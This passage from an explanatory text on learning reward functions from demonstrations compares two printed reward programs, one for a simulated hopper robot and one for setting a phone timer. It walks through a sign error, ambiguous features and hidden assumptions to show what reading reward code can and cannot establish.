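Sapora and colleagues print two complete programs, one for the hopper and one for setting a phone timer, which give very different impressions of how well the method works.

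#### The hopper program

The hopper program reads nine of the robot's 11 numbered features and adds up bonuses and penalties. These are the lines for feature 0, shortened and with the comments paraphrased:

```python
reward += min(0, state[0]) * 2.0    # strong bonus if negative
reward -= max(0, state[0]) * 2.0    # strong penalty if positive
reward -= max(0, -state[0]) * 0.5   # limit on large negative values
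```

The first comment is wrong. The smaller of 0 and a negative number is the negative number, so adding it lowers the reward. If feature 0 is −0.4, the first line contributes −0.8 and the third −0.2, for a total of −1.0. If it is +0.4, the total is −0.8. According to another comment, the expert's values are usually negative, so on this feature the program gives the expert a lower reward than the learner. Feature 1 has the same error.

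A careful reader can find this mistake quickly, which would be impossible in a neural network, but GRACE's search didn't remove it. The search scores a program by its total reward on each state, and the other terms, especially the bonus of three times feature 5, were presumably enough to separate the expert from the rest. Eureka's spin penalty, which shrinks as the object spins faster, remained for a similar reason.

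It is harder to work out what the program rewards the robot for. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Hopper Environment Documentation* lists features 0 and 5 in the standard layout as the torso's height and forward speed. The height starts at 1.25 metres and can't usually be negative. Sapora and colleagues used Brax, so either the features come in a different order there or somebody rescaled the numbers. If the order is different, feature 5 might not be speed.

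The same line of code could then have two meanings, and the code doesn't show which is right. If feature 0 is the height in metres, the program subtracts 2.5 points per step for a robot standing at 1.25 metres and only 1.6 for one crouching at 0.8 metres, so it discourages standing tall. If the feature is rescaled so that 0 is a typical height, the program discourages unusual heights.

The code also leaves out the rules of the episode. Without the true reward's bonus for staying upright, a clumsy robot that loses one point per step would lose 1,000 points by balancing for a whole episode but only 20 by falling over after 20 steps. Whether this incentive to fall matters depends on when the episode ends and how fast PPO finds a policy with positive rewards. Agents trained with GRACE's hopper rewards earned nearly the full true return, so the incentive evidently didn't prevent learning here,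 but a reader could not have known that from the program.

#### The timer program

The timer program is much longer but much easier to understand, because its quantities, such as the open tab and the digits on the screen, have names that any phone owner will recognise.

A reader can therefore question the program's assumptions, and see how to correct them, without knowing any machine learning. According to one comment, the right digits count as success even if the timer hasn't started. That suits a task that only asks for the time to be entered, but not one where the user needs the timer to run. The program also converts the requested time into hours, minutes and seconds, so a request for 90 seconds becomes one minute and 30 seconds. An agent that types 9 and 0 would apparently get no credit for its digits, even if the app accepts them and counts down the right time.

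Both programs are in Python, so the language doesn't explain the difference. The timer program works with text that people already understand, whereas the hopper program works with unlabelled numbers. Withholding the labels made GRACE's result a better test of inference but made its program harder to read. Memery and Subr write that Eureka's reward code lacks interpretability and compositional structure, even though its variables have names. They try to give programs a more meaningful vocabulary with their own event detectors.

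#### What reading can establish

Reading the code can show what the program rewards in a given state, which quantities it ignores and which assumptions it makes. A reader can also run the program on invented states, such as a timer set to 90 seconds, to test situations that no recording contains. These checks complement return and held-out accuracy, which depend on what the agent or the expert happened to do.

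How reasonable a reward function looks is a poor guide to which policy will earn the most reward. The shaped reward gives 0.9 for leaving C and nothing for arriving there from B. A reader might reject it, even though it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward in every corridor. Conversely, one participant in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reasonable-looking reward whose best policy was to drink water forever.

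The code also can't show what the expert wanted. If the reader is the expert, or can ask the expert, a readable program lets them check guesses that would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether an unstarted timer should count. If nobody can answer, reading the code shows only which of the rewards that fit the recordings the search happened to choose.
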